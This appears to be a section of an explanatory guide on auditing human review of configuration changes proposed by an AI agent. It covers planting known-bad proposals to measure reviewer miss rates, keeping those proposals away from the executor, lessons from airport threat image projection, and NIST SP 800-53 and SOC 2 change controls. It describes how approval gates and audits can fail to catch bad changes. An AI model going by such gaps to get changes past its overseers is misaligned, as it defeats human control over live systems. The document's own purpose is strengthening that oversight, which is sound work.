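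Decision time can reveal some approvals that were too fast for proper review. Four seconds isn't enough to read a diff, the evidence and the expected effect. But a ten-minute decision doesn't show careful review, because the reviewer may have spent most of that time on the phone. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a lot of activity can be routine clicking and that someone who appears inactive may be reading carefully. Some of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed described prompting and approving for long stretches while caring only whether the final result worked.

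Counting later reversals reveals some of the mistakes that reviewers approved. The count misses mistakes that haven't caused trouble yet, such as a limit of 5,000 for tenant 212. It also misses good proposals that a reviewer wrongly rejected, because a change that was never applied can't be reversed. And it includes some decisions that were good when made, such as raising a limit for a sale that the tenant then cancelled.

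A second reviewer could judge a random sample of past proposals, both approved and rejected, without seeing the original decision. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to examine the gate more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both reviewers may be missing the same fact.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how mentally demanding the work is, and how well the system recovers. It also points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in a detail the plan omits. To measure detection, the company needs proposals it already knows are bad.

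### Planting bad proposals

Someone outside the review team plants an error by changing one thing in a realistic proposal, then puts the proposal in the queue. The change might be a limit ten times too high, the wrong tenant or a firewall rule that admits every address. The software records the reviewer's decision and then notifies the reviewer that the proposal was a test.

The company can conclude more from an audit with more planted errors. If reviewers miss a share m of bad proposals, the chance that they catch all n independent planted errors is (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 planted errors, that chance is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. So if reviewers catch all 59, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

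| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company must set the number of tests in advance. If it kept testing until the results looked good, the confidence level would no longer be 95%.

Perfect scores will be rare if reviewers perform like the people in the experiments, where the best group stopped 76% of bad requests. If the company's reviewers caught 45 of 59 bad requests, also 76%, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 85%.

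The formula assumes that one result doesn't affect the next. That assumption fails if reviewers warn each other about the test, or if the company plants the same tenfold error fifty-nine times, because a reviewer who learned of the first would look for the others. The result also covers only the kinds of error that the company planted, so a test that uses errors in rate limits doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors in firewall rules.

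Reviewers can also achieve a high catch rate by rejecting every proposal. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, because a bag may be dangerous or harmless and the screener may flag it or clear it. The company should similarly report how many sound proposals its reviewers reject.

### Cost, safety and fairness

If each planted proposal takes 30 minutes to prepare and four to review, 59 of them take about 33 hours of staff time. With 12 real proposals an hour and one reviewer, adding one planted proposal an hour would also raise the mean time to a decision from 20 to 30 minutes. Planting one each working day would barely increase this time, but the test would take about 12 weeks.

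The slower schedule also gives a more realistic result. In an eight-hour day with 96 real proposals, one planted error makes up about 1% of the queue. If bad proposals were much more common than usual, reviewers might look harder for them.

Reviewers will approve some planted errors, so the executor must not be able to apply them. In its test of permission prompts, Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. At the company with 400 tenants, the software could write decisions on planted proposals to a separate store that the executor can't read. As a second safeguard, the executor could reject any proposal whose hash is on a list of planted ones, and refuse all AI changes if it can't read the list. Reconciliation should then find no planted changes on the servers.

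People can still act on a planted proposal by hand. An alarmed reviewer might stop the AI function for every tenant, or an engineer might copy the bad value into a router. The software should therefore reveal the test immediately after the decision, and nobody should plant errors during an outage. An approved planted error must never count as a precedent for later approvals or as part of the model's track record.

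Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when it does so. Each error must be detectable from the approval screen or from a check that reviewers normally make. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the company should fix the screen before blaming reviewers.

Individual scores are mostly luck when each reviewer is tested only a few times. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals in the long run has about a 12% chance of catching six or fewer in a test of ten. Among eight equally good reviewers, there is a 64% chance that at least one will score that badly. The company should use results from a few tests to improve training and the review process, not to discipline anyone.

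### Results from airport baggage screening

Airports have planted errors for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's harmless bag. The screener has to spot the threat and then learns whether it was a test.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threat images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

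Some of that success may come from screeners recognising the tests. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. Reviewers could also learn to recognise planted configuration changes, for example because they lack links to log entries.

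In 2015, undercover testers got potential weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Common Dreams, 2015, citing press accounts of an official investigation). The testers hid the items on their bodies, so the result reflects the scanners and searches at the checkpoint, not how well people read X-ray images of bags. A checkpoint can therefore score well on one planted task and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. Covert tests two years later again found problems with screeners and equipment, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017).

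The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the tests themselves in *Aviation Security* (2016). New X-ray machines had software problems, so the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) left image projection off on some of them for an extended period. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year, and TSA had no regular process for finding out which results were missing. GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends. TSA has since implemented the recommendation to collect complete results. A company should likewise check that its planted proposals reach reviewers.

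TSA also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when a contractor ran these tests than when local staff did. Officials thought screeners had sometimes known they were being tested, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom nobody would recognise. At a small company, reviewers may similarly recognise planted proposals if the same colleague writes them all.

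The choice of tests can also distort the result. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA hadn't fully documented why it chose particular items and screening steps for its covert tests. Its managers were supposed to consider threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. For an approval gate, that would mean planting more errors in firewall rules and deletions than in logging settings, and writing down the reasons.

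### NIST SP 800-53 and SOC 2

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. US federal agencies use it, and so does FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. Two of the catalogue's controls deal directly with changes to a system.

CM-3, the control for configuration changes, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, and approve or disapprove it with explicit consideration of security and privacy effects. The organisation must also document its decisions, keep records for a period it chooses, and monitor the process. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes in the scope, which is a good reason to reconcile the records with the running system.

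The organisation chooses which changes CM-3 covers, so an auditor should compare its list of covered changes with everything the AI function can propose. If rate limits aren't on the list, the organisation could pass the audit without any approvals for changes to them.

CM-5 requires the organisation to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change the system. An auditor might ask for the permissions of the model's, reviewers' and executor's accounts, along with the results of the fault test on the model's account.

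Customers of hosted services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a supplier's controls. This is an examination report, not a certificate (arc42, *SOC 2*). Criterion CC8.1 requires the supplier to authorise, document, test and approve changes, among other steps (quoted in full in Kirkpatrick, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). The accompanying guidance includes a process for approving changes before implementation, according to Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*. Hicomply (2023), a compliance vendor, also lists baseline configurations and a process for emergency changes.

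A SOC 2 Type 2 report is much more useful to a tenant than a Type 1 report. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months. For example, in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor concludes that the controls of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, but this opinion is conditional on the controls operating effectively.

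A company can use some of the same evidence for SOC 2 and NIST's controls, but published mappings differ on how closely the two correspond. The AICPA, which created SOC 2, links its criteria to NIST's controls in 385 pairs. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a separate mapping that relied on ratings by AI models, includes only 135 of those pairs.

CM-3, CM-5 and CC8.1 don't set a minimum catch rate for reviewers. A company could therefore satisfy an auditor with complete records and well-enforced permissions while its reviewers approved most of the bad proposals. A tenant that wants to know how well the reviewers perform should ask for the results of planted tests.

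### Guidance for AI agents

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI as a step towards that draft.

NIST's project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". As of 20 October 2026, its overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still only proposed use cases. Singapore's framework covers agents, but it isn't an audit standard.

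Until NIST finishes an overlay for agents, a company can apply CM-5 to the model's account as it would to a contractor's. The company should list every live setting the account can change, and the list should be empty if the approval gate works.
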